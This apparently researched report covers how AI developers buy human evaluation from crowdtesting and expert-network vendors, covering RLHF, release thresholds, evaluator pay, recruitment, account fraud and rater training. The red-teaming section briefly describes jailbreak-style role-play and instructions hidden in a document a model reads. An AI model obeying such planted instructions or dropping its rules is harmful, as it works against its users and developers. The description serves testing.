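# Outsourced crowdtesting vendors in AI development: who the evaluators are and how their quality is checked

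## What crowdtesting vendors do for AI developers

In crowdtesting, a vendor pays many outside people to test a client's product, and recruits and manages them through an online platform. Crowdtesting started with websites and mobile apps. Since about 2019, vendors have also worked on artificial intelligence, where they compete with several other kinds of business that sell human judgment. In this work, the client is the developer of the AI system, and the people who judge the system's outputs are evaluators. Job listings and research papers also call them raters, annotators, testers or contractors, often for the same job.

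Developers use evaluators' ratings to train models and to decide whether a model is good enough to release. Mistakes in the ratings can therefore affect how a model behaves or whether it is released.

### From bug reports to AI ratings

Applause, the best-known crowdtesting company, began as uTest. According to *Applause*, a student case post from Harvard, Doron Reuveni and Roy Solomon met at a party in Israel in 2007. Both had noticed that software companies mostly tested their apps in house, although the apps had to work for millions of people, in thousands of places, on hundreds of devices. Within three weeks they had contacted 100 testers around the world. The company announced its present name on 5 May 2014. Eight days later it gave the old name to its community of testers, in a release titled *uTest Launches as World's First Professional Network for Testers and Test Engineers* (2014).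 Applause and uTest are the same business, but clients deal with Applause and testers belong to uTest.

In a software job, the client typically supplies the app and a list of things to try. Testers work through the list on their own phones and laptops and file a report for each fault. test IO, another crowdtesting firm, asks them for a title, the page address, plain-English steps to reproduce the fault, the expected and actual results, screenshots or a recording, and a suggested severity. The firm's software compares the title with those of faults already found, merges repeats into the earlier report, removes faults the client already knows about, and passes the rest to a team lead for a final check. At Testlio, a competitor, the test lead also closes out-of-scope reports and is responsible for the structure and content of the end report, according to Sava's *Common Test Lead Responsibilities*.

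Clients need vendors to filter test reports. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) reduces the check to whether a report contains a valid bug and whether someone else has already reported it. *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting* (2018) studied the platform of the Chinese search company Baidu, which received more than 1,000 test reports a day. On average, 82 percent of them duplicated another report, and checking 500 by hand could take a tester almost a whole working day. Those figures come from one platform eight years ago, and a vendor that screens its testers may do better. (Gartner Peer Insights' *Application Crowdtesting Services Reviews and Ratings* divides the market into vetted and unvetted communities.) Still, *More than a Judge* (2026) says the quality of crowdtesting reports "varies dramatically".

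Crowdtesting vendors moved into AI in stages. On 6 November 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *Applause launches reinvented AI solution to make algorithms act more human* (2019), Applause began selling its crowd's services for producing training data as well as for testing. It listed five types of work, and in each the same community could both supply the data and test the product. For a voice assistant, testers would record the many ways people ask for the same thing and later check whether the finished device understood them. In 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, Applause extended the offer to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, with checks for accuracy, bias and compliance with a client's own guidelines. Testlio made a similar move, and in June 2026 it added human testing of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

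These firms had good reason to move into AI work because they already had testers in dozens of countries, a way of matching them to jobs, and clients who were adding AI to their products. Their method of checking work carries over less well. A team lead who doubts a bug report can follow the steps and see whether the app crashes, but there are no steps to follow when an evaluator reports that one chatbot answer is more helpful than another. A second evaluator who disagrees may be no more right than the first.

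### Four kinds of vendor

Crowdtesting firms such as Applause, Testlio and Global App Testing mostly serve companies about to launch a product, for example a shop's shopping assistant or a bank's chatbot. For each project, the vendor puts together a panel, the group of evaluators whose ratings make up one result, and manages the work from start to finish.

Managed rating contractors, such as GlobalLogic, TELUS Digital and Appen, work more like an outsourced department. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, describes such firms as typically employing or contracting workers to deliver a service to a client, and mentions GlobalLogic workers who were improving Google's Gemini models. GlobalLogic's *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions* advertises "Expert Rater Services" in more than 25 languages. This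 work can be hard to identify from outside. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identified 17 firms doing content moderation and data annotation, and found that some described their business only as "call centre services". A worker contracted as a "customer service representative" may label data, moderate content and answer customers in the same job.

Expert networks such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI supply specialists, who are scarcer than ordinary crowdtesters. Their main customers have been the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. But Mercor now wants to build custom tests for ordinary companies that use AI agents, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Applause sells a similar service to similar companies.

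On an open panel or marketplace, the buyer does most of the managing. Sacra's *Prolific for global AI product testing* describes how a team using Prolific picks its own filters, sample size and pay, then sends participants to a survey or a chat window. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, people do small tasks for whoever posts them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts that for its 2022 research, Anthropic hired workers on Mechanical Turk and later on Upwork, a freelancing site. By the time of its Claude 3 model in 2024, the company was using several "data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers for it.

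These groups overlap. Silva classifies Mercor and Scale AI as crowdwork platforms because large pools of online workers take tasks from them one at a time. Amazon can also send a cloud customer's work either to Mechanical Turk or to an outside vendor in its marketplace. When judging a rating, it helps to know who chose the evaluators and who checked them. The buyer does much of this on an open panel, but largely relies on the vendor's assurances with the other three kinds.

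### Training data, evaluation and red teaming

Applause's entry in IBM's partner directory, which IBM has not validated, lists a fairly typical range of services: training data, data for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples), grading of model answers, red teaming, and testing around a release. These fall into three types.

Vendors can collect training data, the material a model learns from. An app that identifies food in photographs needs many pictures of real meals, and a vendor can ask people in twenty countries to photograph their lunch. For a chatbot, people write prompts and ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers.

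Evaluation means scoring what a system produces. The evaluator usually works from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Applause's *AI Evaluation & Benchmarking* lists accuracy, relevance, tone and safety as typical criteria. In one of the company's examples, a sales platform wanted to check a voice agent in 12 languages. Native speakers and a group of AI models ran 300 evaluations and found a critical failure in French transcription before release.

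Applause uses LLM judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of a person. Two judges score each output separately, and if they agree, the score stands. They disagree on roughly one output in six, and a third, stronger model then decides and records why. People review outputs when agreement is low or the stakes are high. Applause puts "automated coverage" above 95 percent, a range it calls directional. If that is close to right, a client who buys human evaluation today may be paying for people to review a small share of the outputs, plus the human work that went into the rubric and the reference answers.

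Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful or wrong output. A tester might ask a model to play a character who ignores its rules, or hide instructions inside a document the model will read. Applause's *AI Safety & Risk Testing* describes a job for a financial software company whose model invented financial products, addresses and personal details during testing. The client then fine-tuned it. Evaluators on the same project also checked about 10,000 responses for offensive content in ten days. That work is closer to ordinary evaluation than to attack, but the term "red teaming" often covers both. Global App Testing's *AI GroundTruth* offers "adversarial exploration" by a varied public and says that these people are "not specialist red teams". Amateurs may well find failures that an expert would never think to look for, but if they find none, that is weak evidence that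 a determined attacker would also fail.

All of these examples come from the vendors' own marketing, and the clients are unnamed. They show what the vendors sell but are poor evidence of how well those services work.

### How a rating trains a model, and how it decides a release

The rating that matters most in training is an evaluator's choice of the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use these choices to change the model.

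1. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write two answers, A and B.
2. An evaluator reads both and picks one. Many evaluators do this for many thousands of prompts.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

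4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent. If A scores one point higher the chance is 73 percent, and with three points it is 95 percent. Training moves the scores until the choices that evaluators really made come out as likely as possible. (Some newer methods drop the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.)

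In step 4, the reward model scores answers in place of the evaluators, based only on their earlier choices. If the evaluators tended to pick longer or more confident answers without checking whether they were true, the reward model will score length and confidence highly, and the main model will learn to produce answers with those qualities. A habit that most evaluators share therefore affects the main model far more than one careless click among 100,000.

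For a release decision, the developer collects the same kind of choice and counts how often evaluators prefer the new model. Suppose evaluators compare the current model with its proposed replacement on 1,000 prompts and prefer the replacement on 560. If the developer's rule is to release at 55 percent or more, the new model is released, but it would not have been if eleven of those choices had gone the other way. Chance alone gives a result from 1,000 prompts a margin of error of about three percentage points in either direction, and that margin does not include errors from careless or poorly chosen evaluators.

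Although the numbers in that example are invented, developers do use crowdtesting this way. Applause advertises results that can "directly inform go/no go release decisions". Its managed evaluation service repeats the same test on each version and compares the score with an earlier baseline. One of its clients, a large retailer, buys 1,500 to 2,000 evaluations a month to compare its shopping assistant with those of competitors.

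### How large the business is

AI developers say little about which vendors they use. According to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services had worked on their models. Silva instead searched media reports, union statements and company publications, and identified 30 suppliers of human data work used by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva says the list is likely incomplete, so these counts are minimums. Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour happens elsewhere.

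Most of the money has gone to the expert networks. Mercor announced on 10 November 2026 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Its co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing a Reuters story with unnamed sources, reported that Surge AI was seeking a valuation of $15 billion in July 2025, in talks then at an early stage, and had yearly revenue of more than $1 billion. Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49 percent of Scale AI, the third large company. The crowdtesting firms look small beside these three. According to the timeline on its website, Applause had revenue of a little over $150 million in 2021 from software and AI testing combined. Silva also cites a forecast that the whole AI data work sector will have revenue of $10.2 billion by 2034. Mercor's annualized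 revenue is already about a fifth of that, so the forecast either defines the sector narrowly or is too low.

Workforce figures need more care because most come from the vendors themselves. Mercor's is from Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Applause's is from *AI Apps & Agents Testing*, and Testlio's is from *Crowdsourced testing for demanding software releases*. Silva's investigation includes Amazon's own figure for Mechanical Turk. Surge AI's comes from Sacra, which researches private companies for investors.

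| Vendor | People | What the figure counts | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | more than 5 million | experts in its network | the vendor's |
| Applause | 1.5 million | testers, experts and end users in its community | the vendor's |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | more than 500,000 | independent contractors available | the vendor's |
| Surge AI | about 50,000 | expert contractors | Sacra's |
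| Testlio | more than 10,000 | "validated" testers | the vendor's, undated |

None of these is a count of people who did paid work in a given month. Applause's number has also varied, from 140,000 in 2014 to 250,000 in 2016 and 1.7 million in a 2023 press release that also gave it as "more than one million".

Foody describes Mercor's five million experts as "getting paid", but most of them probably do little or no paid work for the company at any one time. Divided among five million people, $2 billion a year is $400 each, even if Mercor kept nothing for itself. The same calculation for Surge AI, using Sacra's revenue estimate of $1.2 billion, gives $24,000 each, so Surge's headcount may be closer to the number of people who actually work for it.

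The panel behind any one result is much smaller still. Applause recruited 30 chief financial officers (CFOs) from its community in a week to test a financial analyst agent for the software company mentioned earlier. Another client, a financial company, had a team of CFOs review 500 chatbot prompts.

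## Who the evaluators are and how vendors recruit them

Vendors advertise the size of their pools but say little about the people in them, and evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, so most of what outsiders know comes from a union survey, a few journalists and some lawsuits. Mercor says about 30,000 of its professionals work each week, according to Josh Dzieza's 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. That is less than one percent of the five million experts the company advertises.

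### A union survey of US data workers

The most detailed figures on American evaluators are in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. The survey was open to any adult in the United States who had held a tech-industry job involving data for AI within the past six months, so the sample isn't limited to people who rate chatbot answers.

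The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. A few named Mercor, Prolific or uTest. GlobalLogic employs about 1,400 Google raters, according to The Nation (2025). Half of all respondents had been with their employer for a year or less, and more than half had at least one other job. Of those who gave the information, 52 percent were women and 80 percent were White.

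The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22 percent had at some point been homeless because they couldn't afford to move or find housing. The median hourly wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, who made up 45 percent of the sample, $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. Contractors, however, have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or protection under discrimination law.

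These wages don't account for unpaid time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said their employer paid for such time. Someone with the median wage and hours who waits three unpaid hours a week earns about $13.60 an hour when that time is counted. More than half of respondents also said they were not paid for time spent on qualification tests.

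The percentages from TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* describe 160 people and have no meaningful margin of error, because the sample wasn't random. On the questionnaire's opening page, people read that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". People with a grievance were probably more likely to see the survey and finish it, while people afraid of breaking a confidentiality agreement may have stayed away. A union at Google also reaches Google's raters more easily than it reaches a lawyer who works for Mercor at weekends. The contractors' median wage is based on just 21 answers.

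The survey is much better evidence that certain practices exist than of how common they are. If workers at several vendors independently describe unpaid tests and unexplained suspensions, both very likely happen, but we can't tell from the survey whether they affect a tenth of evaluators or half.

### The move towards professionals

Some of the best-known early work on chatbots took place in Kenya. A 2023 TIME investigation, recounted in UCLA Anderson Review, found that workers there typically earned less than $2 an hour removing offensive content from text for OpenAI's ChatGPT. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco firm that also had workers in Uganda and India.

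Since then, developers have wanted evaluators with professional expertise. According to Dzieza, training on people's grades produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, which lets a model learn by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so developers began to pay professionals to write rubrics detailed enough for someone else, or another model, to grade answers with.

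Mercor started by placing software developers from India with American start-ups and, according to Contrary Research, expanded into AI training in 2024 and 2025. Its chief executive discusses why it pays poets $150 an hour and why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing were recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some at hundreds of dollars an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who accept as professionals who have lost their jobs, writers without enough work, full-time employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

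Advertised rates don't show how much these people earn. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports offers of $100 an hour or more. But *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day in total. That is about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. Most of them probably get few hours or work on lower-paid projects. Mercor doesn't seem to be keeping the difference, since it pays contractors nearly $1.5 billion a year at that rate and its annualized revenue in June was about $2 billion.

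Some lower-paid projects require no expertise. In 2025, about 5,000 people worked through Mercor for Meta, tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor had wanted experts in specific areas of biology but then gave them the same tasks as people without a master's degree. Contractors on Outlier, a Scale AI platform that advertises for skilled people, told Eastern Eye that their tasks had included scraping social media. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli calls Scale AI's hiring of highly educated annotators "window dressing" for investors.

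I would not extend Casilli's verdict to every vendor.

 

A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had steady rubric work for a year. It ran out in late 2025, when the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. That project clearly used his training, but a client can't tell from the number of PhDs in a vendor's pool whether its own panelists rated answers in their own subjects.

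### What remains of the older work

Two large sources of general work ended around March 2024. Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, closed its business in Kenya that month, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Google's $83 million contract with Appen for rating search results was due to end the same month, Chang reported.

Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India, told the Reuters Institute in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* that Invisible Technologies had paid her by the task to blur identities in images, label data and flag incorrect language in Urdu and English. Tech Policy Press describes people in Brazil moderating content through Appen. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also name Venezuela and the Philippines among the countries where researchers have documented low-paid data work, but say there isn't enough public data to estimate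 the size of the global workforce. Outlier still hires around the world and sets pay by local norms, so an account in a rich country is worth far more than one in Kenya or India.

### Pay, contracts and why people take the work

Work for the expert networks is intermittent because developers buy data in batches. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. They produce a batch of data, and the project pauses while the developer checks whether it helped. The developer may then want more data, data from organic chemists only, or nothing. The vendor needs people on call throughout, and it doesn't have to pay independent contractors while they wait.

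In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta early and invited the same workers to a new one, Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at the lower rate.

Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article, arguing that Mercor had so much control over them that it should treat them as employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale AI was settling at the time. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

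Many people like the work, though. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes Carla McCanna, a journalism graduate who earned about $35 an hour on Outlier, worked close to full time and recommended it to classmates. Eliza Partika, a freelance reporter who earned $17 to $20 an hour, called the income "incredibly helpful". Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Of the four journalists who spoke to the Reuters Institute, two earned more from AI work than from journalism and two earned less.

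For some people, flexibility matters more than the pay rate. A third of respondents to the union survey had a disability, and one GlobalLogic contractor had moved to online work after catching COVID three times in a campus job. Many respondents wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning text for ChatGPT, Kenya | typically under $2 | UCLA Anderson Review |
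| Part-time data work, United States | $14.60 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Tagging videos on Mercor's Nova project | $16 | Dzieza |
| Journalists on Outlier, United States | $17 to about $35 | Nieman Lab |
| Copywriting, from an advert for Mercor work | from $45 | Dzieza |
| Poets at Mercor | $150 | Conversations with Tyler |

Workers' positive and negative accounts differ mostly in whether the work was steady. Cory Clark, a Philadelphia photojournalist, stopped looking for freelance assignments to work for Outlier and recommends it to colleagues, but in the summer of 2024 he ran short of projects and had to find another part-time job.

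### From advertisement to first task

One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, went through Mercor's whole process. She had trained as a journalist, then moved into content marketing, where AI had automated much of the work. On LinkedIn she saw a post from a company called Crossing Hurdles, offering copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which pays several hundred dollars for a successful referral. Some people promote its jobs so heavily that several Reddit forums have banned any mention of the company. Outlier's recruiters have approached journalists directly through LinkedIn and Handshake, a job site for students and graduates.

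Vendors next collect a profile of the applicant. Mercor had Katya's résumé. Outlier asks for education and work history, then checks identity by having applicants confirm a phone number and supply tax details and a government ID. According to DeleteMe's summary of its privacy policy, Outlier may also collect selfies and biometric data, and keeps identity records for up to two years. Sharing this data is risky for applicants. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a client because of a data breach. Workers have since sued Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data, according to Bindley (2026) in the Wall Street Journal.

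An AI named Melvin, a male voice with no face, interviewed Katya over webcam. It asked specific questions about her résumé, and she found the conversation strange but largely pleasant. Contrary Research describes Mercor's interview as a structured 20-minute video assessment. Each extra interview costs the company almost nothing, so it has little reason to limit the number. Katya has applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and gotten three, which Dzieza says is not unusual.

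A few weeks after the interview, Mercor emailed her an offer that required her to sign the contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. The software, Insightful, times work to the second and records what the worker does on the computer. Mercor can deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive.

She then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for a developer that managers called only "the client". The project paused after two days, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. A third project resembled the first, but she also had to find prompts that the model would fail on. She had the same amount of time and was paid $8 an hour less.

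### Where the checks fail

An identity check at sign-up can't show who does the work a month later. AlgorithmWatch's reporters tested this by posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome in a WhatsApp group that traded Outlier accounts. "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, offered to open an account in Bartolome's name. He made himself appear to be in Spain by using a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home connection in another country. Ordinary VPNs also hide a user's location, but platforms recognise their addresses and block them. The reporters stopped after Outlier sent a code to the Spanish phone and asked for photo ID.

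They never learned whether Outlier would have approved the account. But Bartolome's ID would have come from a real resident of Spain who had agreed to the deal, so checking the document more carefully might not have helped.

The reporters also placed an ad as an account owner, offering 40 percent of the account's earnings to whoever did the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One showed the reporters a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner gave him half the earnings. Another, who managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

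It is hard to say how common this is. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts, and that Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. But the number of adverts is a bad measure of the number of false evaluators, because some sellers have no account to sell. AlgorithmWatch paid one seller $100 for an Outlier account, and he asked for another $50 and never delivered the account.

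The large vendors ban account sales. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks, Outlier didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals" and fraud detection and investigates suspicious accounts. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that these measures catch some people.

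Someone using a borrowed account can still give good ratings. A chemist in Nairobi can mark a chemistry answer as well as one in Toronto. But a developer that pays for evaluators in Spain to judge whether an answer sounds natural there may get ratings from people elsewhere. One person with several accounts could also rate the same answer twice, and the developer would mistake the matching scores for agreement between two evaluators.

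Credentials are harder to check than identity. A polished résumé proves less now that anyone can have AI write it. A fluent interview shows that someone can talk about a field, but it is weaker evidence than a degree certificate or a marked piece of work. A background check helps only if the vendor pays for one that covers education. Monitoring software also has gaps. Two of the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed had switched off the monitoring software, Insightful, for part of their work.

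Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was supposed to supply Google with experts in relevant fields, is the best-documented failure. Internal documents obtained by Inc. and described by Futurism show that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish and wrong information, and that some of those Scale AI caught returned using a VPN. Scale AI's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called the story inaccurate and said the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam", according to *AI Management* (2025). His reply addresses the spam but not whether the contributors whose work got through had the expertise Google was paying for.

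## How evaluators are instructed and trained, and how a rating is made

After recruitment, evaluators must learn the client's rules for what counts as a good answer. Clients usually keep these rules confidential, but in September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media obtained a set of them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes instruction guides, Slack channels, a rating system and real user prompts from a project in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies.

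### One task on Project Lily

The evaluator opens a dashboard, chooses a task and sees a prompt that a real person typed into ChatGPT. It may be a single question or a whole conversation. Sometimes a "user memories summary" above it describes what the person has used the chatbot for and, in some cases, where in the world they may live. The evaluator writes a summary of what they think the user wants, then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT.

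The evaluator's summary of what the user wants can decide the rating. Suppose a user writes that they have to give a toast at their sister's wedding and barely know the groom. One evaluator thinks the user wants a finished toast, and another thinks they want advice on what to say about someone they hardly know. If answer A is a toast and answer B is a page of advice, the two evaluators will probably prefer different answers, even though both followed the rules. A reviewer who saw only the scores would think they disagreed about the writing, but the summaries show that they disagreed about what the user wanted.

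According to one of the guides, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user intends, gives accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which retells 404 Media's reporting, lists the faults that evaluators look for: emojis, condescension, too much "AI-speak", and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them whatever they say). ChatGPT must not pose as a person. It may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

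Deciding what "appropriately warm" means for a user whose dog has just died is much harder than spotting an emoji, because the chatbot has to be kind without claiming to know how grief feels. One reviewer told 404 Media that the rules constantly change and often conflict, and called the work "very rote", although it reportedly pays more than $50 an hour.

It isn't entirely clear how much accuracy affects a rating. The guide includes accuracy in its definition of an excellent response, but Tech Times UK reports that Project Lily's evaluators flag only obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams check the facts. If both are true, a high rating from Project Lily means that an answer fits the request, reads well and has no obvious mistakes, so a well-written answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could still be rated highly.

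Evaluators on Project Lily don't see usernames and can't ask users what they meant. Evaluators on other projects may know even less. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), 科技迷M (2026) retells the story of Katya, the former journalist who found work through Mercor, and adds that nobody told her what her first project was for. On her second, she judged conversations in which many users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English, scoring how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. An evaluator who knew the client was building a language tutor might reward short, simple sentences, while one who assumed it was a general assistant might find them patronising. Hiding the client's name has one advantage, since evaluators can't favour a company if they don't know whose model they are rating.

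### What OpenAI says about privacy

OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. On its page about the filter, OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too little or too much when it has little context, especially in short texts. Contractors must escalate any task that contains personal information or a potential safety concern, but by then they have already read it. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share the content.

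Removing too much can make an answer impossible to rate. If the filter deletes the name of a town from a question about parking rules, the evaluator can't tell whether ChatGPT cited the right rules. The memory summary restores some of the missing context but reduces the user's privacy somewhat.

Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that 404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the article came out. OpenAI says it may use consumer conversations to improve its models unless the user opts out. Anthropic also has people read chats from users who have opted in, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini shows users a notice that human reviewers see some saved chats. Constantin argues that, under a September 2025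 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice, a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not a contractor could identify them.

### Guidelines, entry tests and calibration

Vendors seldom publish their training materials, so the clearest account of how to write guidelines and test people on them comes from academic research. *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,648 videos for testing whether AI models can predict an accident or crime. People had to mark whether each video showed a risk, when the first warning sign appeared, and what that sign was.

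Three researchers first labelled 60 videos separately and then discussed every kind of disagreement. In one case, a car drifted slowly towards the next lane, and they disagreed about whether the warning began with the first small deviation or only when the car came close to the one beside it. They settled on the earliest moment at which a reasonable observer could see that an incident had become more likely. They also banned guesses about motive, so instead of writing that a person "intends to attack", an annotator had to describe someone holding an object and moving quickly towards another person. After these revisions the researchers reached 96 percent consensus.

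The finished guidelines are much plainer than the paper. The instructions for arson videos have the annotator imagine being a detective. They explain a warning sign by comparing it to the moment before a high five, when the other person looks at you and raises an arm. Each rule comes with a dangerous example and a harmless one, such as a man pouring petrol on a floor and a family lighting a barbecue.

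Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then had to pass a qualification test on 50 of the videos that the researchers had labelled. Passing required agreeing with the experts on more than 98 percent of the yes-or-no labels and more than 90 percent of the timestamps and descriptions. Forty-nine out of 50 is exactly 98 percent, so if the researchers counted one yes-or-no label per video, a worker had to get all 50 right. The researchers kept seven workers.

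A long test matters because people can pass a short one by luck. Someone who labels each video correctly with probability p will get all n right with probability pⁿ, if the videos are about equally hard and one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

| Chance of labelling a video correctly | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of 50 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% |
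| 98% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |

A 50-video test keeps out nearly everyone who gets one video in ten wrong, but it also rejects about two in five of the people who get one in a hundred wrong. The vendor therefore has to recruit more people to fill the same number of places, and someone has to pay for the extra testing. Retakes weaken the test. If workers get three attempts, each with a new set of 50 videos, the chance that someone who is right 95 percent of the time will pass rises from 8 to 21 percent.

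A threshold like this would be hard to set for Project Lily, because three experts who can agree on whether a building caught fire may still disagree on whether a reply is too warm. A vendor that requires near-perfect agreement with its own staff on such questions will select people who share the staff's taste.

Practice items are for training evaluators rather than screening them. The evaluator rates an answer, then sees how an expert rated it and why. Vendors also hide items with known answers among paid tasks to check evaluators who have already qualified. In a calibration meeting, several evaluators rate the same few answers alone, then compare scores and discuss the differences, much as the three RiskCueBench researchers did. The meeting is most useful if someone then changes the guidelines, because otherwise only the people who attended will apply the new interpretation.

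Evaluators also need help with cases that the guidelines don't cover. On OpenAI's projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors, people post examples in Slack and ask each other for advice, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. A second tier of contractors reviews the evaluators' work and writes feedback. Many of the questions in Slack are about whether a colleague's submission came from an AI, which can get that colleague fired. Reviewers must not explain why they suspect AI use, because an evaluator who knows the reason can hide it better next time. As a result, an evaluator whom a reviewer wrongly suspects doesn't learn what to change.

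AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed American data workers and identified problems including inadequate training, unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics.

### Whether training improves ratings

An older experiment gives reason to doubt that a quick briefing helps much. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues (2021) asked people with no special training to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a language model. Participants were right about 58 percent of the time with GPT-2 and about half the time, no better than guessing, with the newer GPT-3.

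The researchers then tried three short forms of training on GPT-3's texts. Some evaluators read detailed instructions, some studied examples with comments, and others saw human and machine texts side by side. Accuracy rose from 50 percent to 55 percent at best, and the improvement across the three kinds of text wasn't statistically significant.

Detecting machine-written text is a different task from choosing the more helpful answer, and both models are long out of date. But the experimenters knew whether a person or a machine had written each text, so they could measure whether people had become more accurate, and not only whether they had come to agree, which is all a study of preferences could have measured.

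Practice with feedback seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025), Milička and colleagues showed about 250 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the others found out only at the end. Those who got immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence matched their results more closely. The others made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

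Long experience may help even more than training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited people who often use language models for their own writing, and the majority verdict of five of them was wrong on one of 300 articles. The study compared people who already differed and didn't train anyone, so it is better evidence for choosing evaluators carefully than for any particular course.

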